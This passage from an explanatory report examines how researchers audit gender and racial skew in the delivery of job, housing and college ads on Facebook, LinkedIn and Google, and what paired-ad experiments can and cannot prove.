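Outsiders have to buy the ads they study, so more precise measurements cost more. Advertising for the job-ad audit cost close to $5,000, and the work took several months. The 2019 Facebook study cost over $8,500, and the later audit of political ads cost around $13,000. To detect a gap half as large, an audit needs about four times as many viewers. In the education audit, $50 bought at least 1,500 viewers per ad. At that price, detecting a gap of 2 points would cost roughly $300 per ad, and a comparison needs at least four ads because the auditor has to run each of the two ads again with the flipped audience.

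Auditors can't buy some of the data they need. Advertisers don't get the platform's predictions about individual viewers, and Facebook doesn't reveal how many of the uploaded voters it matched to accounts. LinkedIn did reveal its match rate, which was only about 12%, so a list of 954,714 voters produced an audience of around 113,000.

Platforms can legitimately withhold some of this information to protect viewers' privacy, but their methods can be crude. LinkedIn, for example, refused to give the size of any audience below 300. Imana and colleagues got around this by asking for the sizes of two larger audiences and subtracting one from the other. The rule made work harder for honest auditors, but anyone determined to invade viewers' privacy could have used the same workaround.

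They recommend differential privacy instead, which adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each answer so that no one can tell whether any particular person is in the data. Noise that typically changes a count by 10 barely matters when the platform reports that 550 of 1,000 viewers were women, but it could ruin a count of 20 viewers from a small minority. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about minorities, though it favours the technique and estimates that a major platform could build such a system in 6 to 12 months. Each researcher would get a limited privacy budget, and every query would use some of it.

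*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes that platforms go further and support audits directly. Vetted researchers would get limited access to the relevance estimators, the models that predict how relevant a piece of content is to each person, with protections for viewers' privacy and the platform's business secrets. An auditor could then compare a job ad's predicted relevance for men and women without buying ads or waiting for an auction. This would get much closer to the cause of a skew than a delivery report does. Delivery audits would still be needed, because who sees an ad also depends on the platform's bids and on rival advertisers. The auditor would also have to trust that these were the same models the platform uses in practice.

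The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to some of this data. They can request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, under a detailed procedure that took effect on 29 October 2025. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so a study of who sees job ads could qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data or if releasing the data would endanger security or trade secrets.

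The rules are less useful for studying race, because they give access to data that a platform already has, and many platforms choose not to collect data on race. Inferring race from names and addresses may not solve the problem in Europe, because EU privacy law may treat the inferences as personal data that require consent.

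## Separating the optimizer's effect from the market's

A skew in who sees an ad can have at least five causes. The advertiser may have targeted one group more than another. More men than women may have been online while the ad ran. Other advertisers may pay more to reach women and so outbid this one when the viewer is a woman. The platform may have shown the ad to more people like those who had already clicked on it. Or, before anyone saw the ad, the platform's models may have predicted that one group was more likely to respond.

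An auditor who runs two ads can stop each cause from creating a difference between them:

| Possible cause | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's targeting | Give both ads the same inclusive targeting |
| Who is online | Run both ads at the same time |
| Rivals paying more for one group | Give both ads the same audience, schedule and budget, so they face the same rivals |
| Viewers' reactions to the ad | Compare ads that look identical to viewers |
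| The platform's predictions | Compare ads that look identical to the software |

Careful scheduling is enough for the first three controls. The last two are harder to apply separately because the software normally processes the same ad that people see.

An advertiser can target through pictures as well as through the platform's targeting options. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) documents advertisers that ran many job campaigns picturing people of only one gender. If the platform then shows pictures of men mostly to men, the advertiser has in effect chosen a male audience without using the targeting options.

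### An ad for careers in science

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, made the best-known case that the market can produce a skew even when nobody is prejudiced. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries. The ad read "Information about STEM careers", with a picture representing the different fields, and targeted all adult men and women. The website initially offered at most $0.20 a click, then up to $0.60 in 29 mostly wealthier countries where the ad was gaining viewers slowly.

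Men received 2.53 million impressions, 28% more than the 1.98 million women received. The gap ranged from 15% among people aged 18–24 to 45% among those aged 35–44. Women who saw the ad also tended to see it more often than men did, so the gap in the number of different people reached was probably larger. Yet women clicked at a higher rate, on 0.167% of impressions on average, compared with 0.131% for men.

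Lambrecht and Tucker then considered other explanations. Women did not seem to use Facebook less than men. They made up 54% of its American users and were more active. Facebook's planning tool counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, against 26 million men. The ad did not seem to put women off either. When 152 Americans rated how likely they would be to click on it, men and women both averaged about 2.1 out of 5.

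If the software had learned local attitudes to working women, the gap should have been larger in countries where women have fewer opportunities. The gap in the number of people reached didn't vary significantly with women's employment, women's education or a World Bank index of gender equality. The gap in impressions was smaller in countries with more secondary education for women, which fits this explanation, but larger in countries where more women work.

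The remaining explanation was price. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. For women aged 25–44, the difference works out to 10 to 12 cents. At an unrelated online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which may explain why rival advertisers would pay more to reach women. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker argues that the same economics would apply to ads for housing, insurance or shoes.

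The website paid about 12 cents per click for both men and women, so its own bills showed no premium. But one would expect this if the website had a fixed maximum bid and lost the more expensive auctions, because an advertiser sees only the prices of the clicks it bought.

Smaller tests in the United States had similar results. When the viewer's gender was known, men received 59% of impressions on Google's display network, 56% on Twitter and 86% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more often than women, at about twice the rate, so its predictions may have added to the skew there.

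The click rate is the weak point in this argument. The optimizer chose which women saw the ad, and if it picked only those it rated most likely to click, they would click often even if women in general cared less about the ad than men did. The price differences also don't closely match the gaps in impressions. At ages 45–54 the premium for women was only about 3 cents, yet men still got 37% more impressions. Lambrecht and Tucker call their result about rivals' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right. They ran one ad at a time, and a single ad can't show whether women saw it less because they were more expensive to reach or because the optimizer predicted they were less likely to click.

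### Two causes, one audience

An invented auction shows how competition alone can skew an ad's audience. Suppose the platform predicts no difference between men and women for a job ad, so the ad is worth 0.07 to it with either viewer. The only competing ad is from a retailer that values female viewers more. That ad's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.10 for a man and anywhere from 0 to 0.14 for a woman. The job ad therefore wins 70% of its auctions for men and 50% of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, its audience is 58% male.

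The earlier auction with one variable rival also ended at 58%, but only because the platform predicted fewer clicks from women. The advertiser's report would look the same in both cases.

Spending more money doesn't tell them apart. If the employer doubles its bid, and the ad's value doubles with it, the ad wins every auction in either case and the audience becomes evenly split. What does help is a second ad with a different appeal, such as one for nurses:

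| | Women cost more | Platform predicts fewer clicks from women |
|---|---|---|
| First ad | 58% male | 58% male |
| First ad, value doubled | 50% male | 50% male |
| Second ad | 58% male | 42% male |

If price is the only cause, the second ad is also worth 0.07 for everyone and reaches the same audience as the first. If predictions are the cause, the platform may rate the second ad at 0.05 for men and 0.07 for women, and the two ads' audiences then differ by 17 points.

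### Budgets from $1 to $50

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tried both approaches in *Discrimination through optimization*. They first varied the budget, running one ad at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 a day, several times at each level, without changing its content or target audience. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The pattern appeared whether they targeted all American adults on Facebook or their lists of random phone numbers.

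This fits the idea that it costs more to reach women, since an ad with a one-dollar budget bids low and loses the expensive auctions. It also makes sense that men's share ended up below half, because an ad that won every auction would reach an audience with the same gender mix as Facebook's American users, most of whom are women.

The paper concludes that market effects alone can skew delivery, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that, because Facebook's predictions about who would click could produce the same pattern. If Facebook had expected men to click more on this ad, it would have shown the ad to men first and reached more women as the budget grew. Repeating the test with a cosmetics ad would have helped separate the two explanations. If women cost more to reach, a larger budget should increase their share of the audience whatever the ad is about, but if predictions were responsible,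 a larger budget for cosmetics should increase men's share. Without that test, the market explanation rests on the budget experiment and Lambrecht and Tucker's price data, which together make it plausible but don't prove it.

The team still used this result to design every later experiment, giving the ads it compared the same budget, usually $20 a day.

### Bodybuilding, cosmetics and invisible pictures

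Next, the team varied the content by running a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad at the same time, with the same budget and the same targeting, which included adults of any gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. Targeting, time of day and rivals' prices can't account for the gap, because they were the same for both ads.

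To find out which part of an ad affected who saw it, the team stripped the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads down to a link and a blank image, then added the other parts back. The stripped-down ads reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male, so even the address of the linked website had a small effect. Adding the text or the headline changed little. Adding the picture made the bodybuilding ad's audience 91% male and the cosmetics ad's audience 5% male.

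Two explanations remained. Facebook might have predicted who would like the pictures, or learned from the first people who saw them. The skew was there from the start of delivery, which favours prediction. After both ads had run for six and a half hours, the team swapped their pictures while the ads were still running. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Click rates for men and women showed no significant change that could explain the reversal. This is only modest evidence, since ads this small collect few clicks in an hour and a real change could easily have gone unnoticed.

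The strongest experiment used pictures that viewers couldn't see, so their reactions to the content couldn't affect the results. The team took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and used the transparency data in the image files to make copies that were 98% transparent. The files still contained the details, but a person looking at the ad saw a white square, which the researchers confirmed by showing the ads to themselves. They then ran ads with the ten visible pictures, the ten invisible copies and five truly blank images, all with the same headline, text and link.

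When the team targeted all US adults, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible "masculine" pictures and 44% for the invisible "feminine" ones. With the phone-number lists, the figures were 43% and 39%. Viewers couldn't have reacted differently to two white squares, so Facebook's software must have sorted the ads by the contents of the image files. The visible and invisible versions also had statistically indistinguishable audiences, which suggests that viewers' reactions to the pictures added little to the software's initial sorting.

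The researchers had to run this test with the reach objective, because under the traffic objective Facebook restored some of the pictures' contrast, which made them visible. So the software sorted these ads by gender even though the researchers hadn't asked it to optimize for clicks.

As the team expected, a larger audience gave the optimizer more room to be selective. But the later audit of political ads tended to find stronger skews in smaller audiences, so the effect of audience size may not follow a simple rule.

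### Eleven jobs

People who like cosmetics may lose little if bodybuilders don't see the ads, so the team moved on to job ads. It first used ads for lists of the year's best albums to check that its method could detect race. The audience was 80% white for a country music list, 13% white for a hip-hop list, and 45% white for a general top 30 list.

It then advertised eleven kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, with links to real listings. Each job's ad had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All 55 ads ran for the same 24 hours with the same audience, budget and objective (traffic). Averaging over the five versions keeps any one picture from determining a job's result, though the text and the type of scene still differed between jobs.

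| Job | Audience, averaged over five pictures |
|---|---|
| Lumber worker | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Janitor | over 65% female, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

For most pairs of jobs, the ads reached significantly different audiences. The paper argues that competing advertisers can't explain the differences, since all the ads faced the same competition.

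The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones. For the job ads, the team used only one version of its North Carolina audience and never swapped the regions assigned to each race. A preference for lumber jobs around Raleigh, where many of the white voters lived, would therefore look like a racial skew.

### Houses and a generic ad

The team fixed this problem in the housing test by running every ad to both an original and a flipped audience. It advertised homes to rent and to buy, some cheap and some luxurious, and ran a comparison ad with generic text unrelated to housing that linked to Google. This time the audiences differed little by gender, but they did differ by race. The audience for the luxury rental ad was about 73% Black, compared with 51% for the ad for cheap houses to buy.

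The generic ad reached an audience that was about 72% Black, even though the team had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters. The luxury ad's audience was therefore ordinary for this list of people at this time. The unusual ad was the one for cheap houses. Its audience was 51% Black, which nearly matched the uploaded list but included a far larger share of white people than the generic ad's audience did.

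A list with equal numbers from each group can still produce an uneven audience, because some groups are more likely to have Facebook accounts that match the list, to be online during the test or to be cheap to reach. In their 2025 audit of Meta, Imana and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white people and found that deliveries were 42% Black and 58% white. Matching explained nearly all of this gap, because 43% of the people Meta had matched to accounts were Black. *Discrimination through optimization* similarly counts a difference in its own data as skew only when two ads that run together reach different audiences.

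### How far the inference goes

The design proves that the content of the team's ads changed who saw them, and that Facebook's automated analysis of an image was enough to cause this. It doesn't fully prove that Facebook made different predictions for men and women, or for Black and white people, each time there was a gap in who saw an ad.

Two ads can still reach different audiences because one appeals more to everyone. Suppose women cost more to reach, as in the invented auction, and one ad is worth 0.07 for every user while another is worth 0.14. The first ad's audience is 58% male and the second's is 50% male, although the platform's predictions for each ad ignore gender. Both ads face the same rivals, but the more appealing ad loses to fewer of them, as it would with a bigger budget.

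The budget experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could matter for gender. Multiplying the budget by fifty moved the share of men by a little over 10 points. The lumber and supermarket ads were 75 points apart, so general appeal can't be the main reason for that gap. The team reported its budget test only by gender, so there is no such check for race. The two housing ads did differ by about 22 points, but it is less clear that Facebook matched houses to viewers by anything that tracks race.

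The experiments also reveal little about ads in general, because the team chose the jobs, wrote the text and picked the stock photos. According to the paper, other lumber ads may reach different people. The results also don't show which feature of the housing ads mattered. A few dozen ads can show that the system can produce large skews, but measuring how common they are would require a representative sample of real campaigns, and Facebook did not publish the data for that in 2019. The design also doesn't account for who is qualified for each job, which would require a different pair of ads.

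### Facebook's answer, and whether accurate predictions count

Before the study appeared, the US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising, and the company answered that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. Facebook didn't dispute the study's results in its statement to The Intercept after they came out. A spokesperson said the company opposed discrimination in any form, had been examining its delivery system and was exploring more changes. Facebook also asked the researchers to relabel their charts of racial make-up as estimates, and they did.

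When a follow-up audit appeared two years later, spokesperson Tom Channick was more direct about the mechanism. He said that the system uses many signals to "try and serve people ads they will be most interested in" (The Intercept, 2021). He thus more or less conceded that delivery sorts viewers by predicted interest, but he also defended the sorting. His defence raises the question of whether the platform causes a skew that reflects a real difference in interest.

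One can argue that the optimizer doesn't cause the skew in who sees job ads. More men than women might click on lumber jobs on any website, even one that shows every vacancy to everyone. If so, an accurate model only reflects an existing difference, and the advertiser benefits from it.

But a woman who wants to work in lumber can find the job on a website that lists everything, whereas Facebook decides whether to show her the ad, and she can't see that it has. According to the 2019 paper, people can usually remove an interest that Facebook has assigned to them but can't correct a guess that they are *not* interested in something. A man curious about women's magazines can buy one, but he has no equivalent way to browse the ads that Facebook shows to other people.

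It is also hard to verify that the predictions are accurate. The obvious test is to show an ad to men and women at random and compare their click rates, but the optimizer interferes with this as it does with A/B tests. The predictions were clearly wrong for the invisible pictures, since nobody could have found one white square more interesting than another. But those pictures were a trick, and they tell us little about the system's accuracy with normal ones.

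The platform chose to deliver ads based on the predictions, so it causes the resulting skew whether or not they are accurate. Their accuracy affects whether the platform can justify that choice. The market effect is more of a joint product, because the platform runs the auction but other advertisers' bids set the prices.

### What others have found since

In 2020, journalists repeated the job experiment in Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Switzerland for AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*. They advertised six occupations, targeting the ads only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed the ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. At the same time, it showed the ad for child care workers to 6,456 women and 258 men, even though the ad used the masculine form of the job title. Journalismfund.eu, which supported the investigation, says the pattern for these two jobs appeared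 in all five countries.

The journalists also confirmed the importance of pictures. In France they ran several ads for the same page of truck-driving jobs, changing the wording to a feminine or gender-inclusive form, or replacing the picture of a truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. Who saw the ads depended mostly on the picture.

The journalists' results on Google were weaker. No two ads there differed by more than 20 percentage points, and in Germany women saw the truck-driver ad most. The journalists had to set bids by hand on Google, while Facebook bid for them, so the difference between the platforms may come from the bidding as much as from the platforms' predictions. The evidence for strong sorting by gender is mainly about Facebook.

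The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test in Britain in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw its ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse ad and 77% for the psychologist ad. In 2023 the group tested ads in six countries, and Ekklesia reported that across them men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads.

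Some countries were exceptions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist ad in India were women, and the pilot ad was more balanced in South Africa. The system may learn local patterns instead of applying one stereotype everywhere. Or fewer women in India may have been online or affordable to reach with ads, in which case 39% might even be high. Telling these explanations apart would take a neutral comparison ad in the same country, like the generic ad in the housing test.

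These European and British tests show that the pattern for stereotyped jobs is large and repeatable. They reveal less about its cause, because none of them included invisible pictures or varied the budget. Some evidence about the cause has since come from a complaint against Meta in the Netherlands. In October 2026 Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that brought the complaint, described the hearing in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* and said Meta had acknowledged that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ads. If so, the algorithm didn't need proxies to sort people by gender in the Netherlands, though this account comes from Meta's opponent in the case.

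The 2019 percentages are out of date for job and housing ads in the United States, because Meta now adjusts how it delivers those ads. But skew still occurs outside researchers' test ads. Corpus and Koenecke had to design a way to reduce it in a real campaign for small business owners in 2026.

Researchers have done much less to follow up on the market effect. Facebook no longer reports suggested bids in the detail that Lambrecht and Tucker used, so outsiders can't repeat their price comparison in the same way. But an ordinary advertiser could run the budget experiment, and repeating it by race, with ads that appeal to different groups, would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

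## Ruling out differences in qualification

Facebook could accept all the figures for the lumber and supermarket job ads and still defend the result on the grounds that the two jobs call for different experience. If more men than women in the audience had worked with timber, an optimizer looking for suitable applicants would show the lumber ad mostly to men, and Title VII's exception for genuine job requirements might cover the result. The 2019 experiments can't rule out this explanation because the jobs differed both in the qualifications they required and in who usually does them.

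Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit of job ads to rule out differences in qualification as an explanation for who sees which ad. They simultaneously advertised the same kind of job at two employers, one with few women in that job and one with many more. Anyone qualified for one opening was roughly as qualified for the other, so qualification alone would not explain why the two ads reached different people.

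Suppose 45% of the people in an audience who can drive and own a car are women. If qualified men and women are online equally often, a platform that goes by qualifications alone should show two ads for driving jobs to audiences that are each about 45% female. If one ad's audience is 35% female and the other's is 55%, differences in qualification don't explain the gap. They could explain the same gap between ads for lumber and supermarket jobs, because each job has a different pool of qualified people.

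### Drivers, engineers and sales staff

The team chose three kinds of job and found a pair of employers for each:

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Women's share | Employer with more women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | 2% | Instacart | over 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | 14–19% | Netflix | 35% |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | 18% | Reeds Jewelers | 62% |

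Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the driving jobs were in North Carolina, and the sales figures are for car dealerships and jewellery stores in general. But for the test, they only have to be right about which employer has more women.

Each ad linked to a real opening and showed a company logo or office instead of people. The researchers spent $50 on each and chose the conversion objective, which they expected most employers to want. They ran every pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn, targeting three audiences of North Carolina voters, each roughly half female.

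On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap, always in the direction of the gender makeup of the employers' existing staff. For example, the audience for the Domino's ad had a higher share of men than the audience for the Instacart ad. For the sales jobs, the Z-scores were 11 or higher, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. With 4,000 impressions per ad, a Z of 11 means a gap of about 12 percentage points. The team counted impressions instead of people, but even an average of four showings per person would only halve Z.

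Some pairs are better matched than others. Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 study but not on this one, called the design "very clean" in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He granted that selling cars might take different qualifications from selling jewellery, but considered the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible. Nvidia and Netflix might also need engineers with different specialisms. The delivery driver pair is therefore the best evidence against the qualifications defence, and the other pairs mainly show that the pattern isn't limited to delivery jobs.

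Having three pairs also helps with a problem from the earlier experiments. An ad that appeals more to everyone can win more of the expensive auctions for women, which could produce a gap in any one pair. But this could explain all three gaps only if the employer with more women had the more appealing ad in every pair. If appeal were unrelated to the share of women on the staff, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

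### When the employer asks only for reach

Facebook could also have argued that the employer asked for conversions and the optimizer found the people most likely to convert. To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the three pairs on Facebook with the reach objective.

The gaps between the ads shrank for all three kinds of job, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. The exceptions were one driver run and one sales run.

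The request for conversions can't explain a skew that occurs without it. Since both ads competed against the same rivals, the remaining gap probably comes from the platform's judgement of how well each ad suits each viewer, which can still affect delivery through the quality score. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform is responsible for any discrimination under the reach objective.

The defence is stronger for the part of the skew that disappeared. The estimate of that part is less certain, because the researchers ran the two objectives at different times and on different audiences, so other things could have changed. But the direction was the same for every job, and Burtch and colleagues later found much less divergence under awareness objectives in Meta's own data. An employer who asks for applicants therefore probably adds to the skew.

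The skew doesn't prove that the employer wanted it or could have foreseen it. The researchers had told Facebook these were job ads, and the platform alone decided how to pursue conversions. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, told The Intercept that Facebook "may be overruling advertiser desires for broad and diverse outreach". That description fits the reach ads well. Applying it to the conversion ads requires a further assumption, because the advertiser had asked Facebook for conversions rather than broad outreach.

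### How much the LinkedIn result can bear

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The exception was one of the sales runs, with a Z of 2.15 at most. This is weak evidence of skew, because nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result even if the platform treats every pair of ads identically. The direction of the skew is also unclear, because the paper calls it the opposite of what the researchers expected but describes it as more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they had predicted.

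For one of the three audiences, the paper gives the number of men and women who saw each ad. A positive gap in this table matches the employers' existing staff:

| Job | Women, employer with fewer | Women, employer with more | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 49.2% | 54.5% | 5.3 points | −1.2 to 11.8 |
| Engineer | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.5 points | −5.7 to 6.7 |
| Sales | 52.5% | 46.4% | −6.1 points | −13.7 to 1.5 |

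The team could classify only 305 to 512 impressions per ad, so every interval is wide. The driver result alone is compatible with a skew as large as Facebook's. But the three gaps average almost exactly zero, with an interval of about −4 to 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with an optimizer that consistently reproduces the makeup of employers' staff. A gap of 12 points would have given a Z above 3 in any of these comparisons.

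The missing locations matter less when comparing two ads than when measuring one, because both ads in each pair were missing nearly the same proportion. The two sales ads, for example, were missing 33% and 31%. These losses mostly cancel out in the comparison unless the missing viewers of the two ads differed by gender in a way that the visible viewers did not.

Name matching may be a bigger problem. The team inferred LinkedIn viewers' gender from their county but uploaded only first and last names. A man from one half of the state could therefore have matched a namesake in the other half, whom the team would have counted as a woman. Imana and colleagues later showed with race that labelling errors make a real gap look smaller. If a fifth of the viewers were mislabelled, a 12-point gap would have appeared as about 7 points, close to the smallest gap these samples could detect.

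So LinkedIn probably did not have as large and consistent a skew as Facebook in these jobs, but it may well have had a smaller one. To explain the difference, Korolova suggested in The Independent's *Study* (2021), an Associated Press report, that LinkedIn might have been deliberately reducing bias, or that Facebook might have been better at picking up real-world imbalances from its users. LinkedIn said the findings agreed with its internal review. It had published work on fairness in some of its recommendation systems, but the researchers knew of no public claim that it had done the same for ads.

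### The same test with colleges

Meta has since changed how it delivers job, housing and credit ads, but those changes do not cover education ads. Between April 2023 and April 2024, Imana and colleagues applied the paired design to college ads, looking for differences by race instead of gender.

The researchers compared for-profit colleges, where 25% of students are Black, with public colleges, where 14% are. They cite studies finding that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. A woman who isn't shown an ad for a driving job misses an opportunity, but the possible harm here is that a Black viewer who sees more ads for a low-quality college takes on debt for a degree of little value.

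Colleges have entrance requirements, so the team needed an equivalent of matched job qualifications. They looked for four-year colleges that admitted about half of applicants or more and offered part-time degrees online, so that neither grades nor distance would matter much. Each also had to have at least 5,000 students and advertise actively on Meta. This left three for-profit colleges and nine public ones, from which the team made three pairs:

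| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | 79% | Colorado State | 7% |
| American InterContinental | 29% | Fort Hays State | 2% |
| Monroe | 42% | Arizona State | 7% |

The team made the first set of ads as neutral as it could. Each showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, above the same invitation to enrol in an online degree. Only the college's name, its picture and the linked website differed. The team ran each pair of ads on an original audience and a flipped one, for six comparisons in all.

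In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black people than the ad it was paired with, and the difference was significant in five. For the Strayer and Monroe pairs, it was significant on both audiences. For American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, it was not significant on the flipped audience, possibly because the racial make-up of their students differs least. In one of the Strayer runs, the gap was 7 percentage points.

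The team used a one-sided threshold, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. But five of the six results survived Holm's correction, which requires even the weakest of the five to have a Z of at least 1.96, so all five would also pass the ordinary two-sided test.

The team also repeated the experiment with Florida and North Carolina instead of regions within one state. In one case, the audience for a for-profit ad was about 52% Black, but it was 70% Black for the same ad after the team swapped the states. Either figure would therefore have meant little without the paired ad.

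### Real ads, and colleges with past legal trouble

Colleges don't advertise with plain logos, so the researchers also tested ads from the colleges' own campaigns. They chose one ad per college from Meta's public ad library, each showing a face of the race that appeared most often in that college's ads. That race was Black for every for-profit college and white for every public one.

The skew grew in all six comparisons and was now significant for all three pairs. In the Strayer example, it rose from 7 points to 11. With samples near the study's minimum of 1,500 people per ad, a 4-point rise could easily be chance. But if each gap was equally likely to grow or shrink, all six would grow only about once in 64 tries.

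The colleges share responsibility for this increase because they chose the pictures. The researchers treat the increase as the platform amplifying cues in the ads, which seems fair given what the invisible pictures showed about Facebook's software. But the real ads also differed in wording, so faces may not account for the whole increase.

The team then turned to DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities on a list of colleges that had faced legal action over their marketing or recruitment. (Keiser gave up its for-profit status in 2011.) The researchers wanted to know whether Meta would skew the delivery of these universities' ads even if the universities had since begun targeting everyone equally. They again used real ads, and paired the private universities with the same three public ones. Each private university's ad reached an audience with a larger share of Black people,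 and two of the three gaps were significant. DeVry's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

This is the weakest part of the audit as a test of qualifications. DeVry admits 44% of applicants and Colorado State 98%, so the two don't have similar entrance requirements. The team also didn't test these universities with neutral ads, so it can't separate the effect of the university from that of its pictures. The results do show that universities with this history can target a racially balanced audience and still reach a skewed one.

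### Which objections stand

A viewer could be equally qualified for two openings and still have a reason to prefer one. The education audit names two such reasons, ties to a college's former students and familiarity with its brand. The researchers reply that they chose non-elite colleges and targeted random people in states with no particular link to those colleges. They add that Meta's limits on access restrict what outsiders can control for.

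Alumni ties probably don't explain the gap. Having a parent who attended helps with admission to a selective college, but Strayer and American InterContinental accept everyone. A relative's experience might still make someone more interested in a school, but this seems unlikely to produce a consistent gap across a random sample of voters far from the campus.

The reply about brands is less convincing. For-profit colleges advertise heavily, and critics have accused them of targeting racial minorities, so Black viewers in North Carolina may know the name Strayer better than white viewers do. Random sampling doesn't remove a difference that exists throughout the population. The researchers expected Meta's models to learn from this history of recruitment, so familiarity may be part of how the skew arises. That would make it a poor excuse for the skew, because the platform would be extending the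 colleges' past targeting to an advertiser who had asked for a balanced audience.

A real difference in interest is even harder to rule out. Men may click on Domino's ads more often than women do because of hours, safety or pay. Korolova acknowledged in The Intercept that past behaviour could have caused the skew. Neither audit can show whether the optimizer learned from the make-up of the staff, from clicks on similar ads or from something else correlated with them. The education audit is more open to this objection because it used only the traffic objective, so it can't show how much of the skew would remain if a college chose reach instead.

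In reply, Korolova questioned whether interest should count. "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user whether they are likely to engage," Korolova told the Associated Press, adding that a group's past lack of interest is no reason to deny its members the chance. In an interview with USC's Viterbi engineering school, Basileal Imana gave the example of a woman who wants to be a doctor but might see mostly ads for medical assistants, because the system has learned that more women hold those jobs.

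That is a good argument about what platforms ought to do, but it doesn't answer the factual objection. Still, the objection doesn't support the qualifications defence, because a platform that cites clicks to defend the skew is no longer claiming to have found the people best suited to a job. It would also have to show that the skew was in proportion to the difference in interest, and an auction can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a very lopsided audience.

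Researchers can remove differences in interest by varying the viewer instead of the ad. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created identical male and female worker profiles on China's four largest job boards and compared the jobs recommended to each. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience, which are small but precisely measured differences. Since the profiles matched, neither qualifications nor individual tastes could explain these differences. But invented job-seekers lack the years of real browsing history that an ad platform can use to sort people without looking at their gender, so this method could miss much of what the paired ads detect.

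### Other platforms since 2024

*Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements* (Wu, 2025), a Princeton thesis, reports 61 experiments on Google's Display Network, which places ads on many websites and apps. Where the ads appeared had the largest effect on the audience's gender balance. Audiences were consistently about 63% male when the ads ran across the whole network, the default, but 50% male when they ran only on YouTube's website. Changing the implied gender of the people pictured had no consistent effect.

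Wu's result also shows that paired ads can miss a skew that affects both ads equally. If two employers accept Google's default, both ads may reach audiences that are 63% male, and the gap between them will be zero. An auditor would correctly report that the platform treated the ads alike, even though fewer women than men saw each job. The same limitation applies to LinkedIn's null result, although the ads there reached roughly equal numbers of men and women among the viewers the team could classify.

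No one seems to have published a repeat of the matched-job test on LinkedIn's ads or on TikTok's. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) audits TikTok's ads, but it examines the effects of a viewer's behaviour and the price of their device. The more recent work on LinkedIn concerns the tool that recruiters use to search for candidates. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) tests that tool for bias by gender and race.

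## Applying the test to job and candidate rankings

A recruiter who searches LinkedIn for welders gets a list of people, and a job-seeker who opens a job board gets a list of vacancies. In both cases, the platform's optimizer scores each candidate or vacancy and sorts the list by score. Apart from paid listings, nobody bids for a place, so rival advertisers' bids can't cause a skew.

The roles also change in candidate search. The recruiter both gives the instructions and sees the resulting list, while the candidates who could lose out are on the list and never see it.

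### Small differences in score, large differences in attention

An ad either wins its slot or doesn't appear. In a ranked list everyone appears, but people look mostly at the top. Suppose a search returns five men and five women, and the platform predicts that each man has a 31% chance of replying to a message and each woman a 30% chance. The men take the top five places. The women's share of the recruiter's attention then depends on how quickly the recruiter loses interest:

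| Attention paid to position *i* | Men's share | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) | 65% | 35% |
| Falls as 1 ÷ *i* | 78% | 22% |
| Stops after the fifth person | 100% | 0% |

In practice the two groups' scores would overlap, which would soften the split.

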